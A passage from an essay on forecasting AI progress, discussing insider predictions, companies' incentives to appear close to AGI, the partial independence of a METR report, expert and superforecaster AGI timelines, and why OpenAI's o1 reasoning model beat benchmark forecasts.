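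Inside knowledge did not always help. According to Noam Brown, OpenAI did not foresee its own Navier–Stokes solution even a few days beforehand. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is weak evidence about insiders in general, because hundreds of well-known people were making predictions and somebody was likely to be right.

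Company leaders also benefit from appearing close to AGI. Investors pay more for shares in a company that seems likely to build it, and talented researchers may prefer to work there. thezvi asks why so many forecasters needed METR's report before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. One good reason is that a claim provides almost no evidence if a company would make it whether or not it was true. The companies' claims may have been accurate, but outsiders could not tell from the claims alone.

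An independent report is better evidence, but METR is only partly independent. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version because the data could help competitors, and that METR's access depends on the company's permission. Most readers therefore cannot check whether the data support the conclusion. Any forecast based on the best-informed people has this problem, because there is usually a reason to keep their information secret.

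AI experts outside the companies and superforecasters now differ little on when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' date for the Olympiad medal was five years later than the experts', but their date for AGI is three years earlier, so neither group is consistently more optimistic.

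### A new idea, more money or a badly chosen test

Forecasters can misjudge when AI will reach a benchmark because nobody foresaw an idea, because developers spent more than anyone expected, or because the benchmark was easier than it looked. The argument about missing insights applies only to the first cause. All three can contribute to the same error, as they did when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

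In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 74 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, while the company's previous leading model solved 12 percent. Forecasters extrapolating from earlier models had little reason to expect such a jump.

The idea behind o1 was only partly new. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps, and reinforcement learning was decades old. OpenAI made the combination work on a large scale. In January 2025, only four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and described how it was trained. Other researchers evidently had most of what they needed, but many had not known that this was the approach to pursue.

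Spending mattered too, because OpenAI found that o1 improved both with more training and with more computing time for each answer. There may be no correct way to divide the credit between spending and a new idea. Suppose an old method scores 10 percent on a small budget and 15 percent on a large one, while a new method scores 15 percent on the small budget and 60 percent on the large one. Whichever change is counted first, the larger budget or the new method, adds 5 points, and the other adds 45. A forecaster who foresaw only one of them would have expected 15 percent, which is 45 points too low.

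The choice of test added to the surprise. Benchmark designers like problems whose answers a computer can mark easily and objectively. Developers can train reasoning models on the same kind of problem, because a computer can check each attempt. The new method was therefore likely to help most on the kind of task that forecasters had been asked about. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that people do at work. Forecasters who expected slower progress in AI generally might have been less wrong than their benchmark forecasts suggest.

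AI Impacts' December 2024 survey came about three months after o1's release, so the researchers who gave 2054 as the date for a major mathematical result could already have read about the method. Todd, forecasting nearly a year after the release, thought there might be a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas. That was a reasonable guess at the time. Nobody had yet used reasoning models on open problems at the scale OpenAI would try in 2026, so a forecaster could know about the method without knowing how well it would work on such problems.
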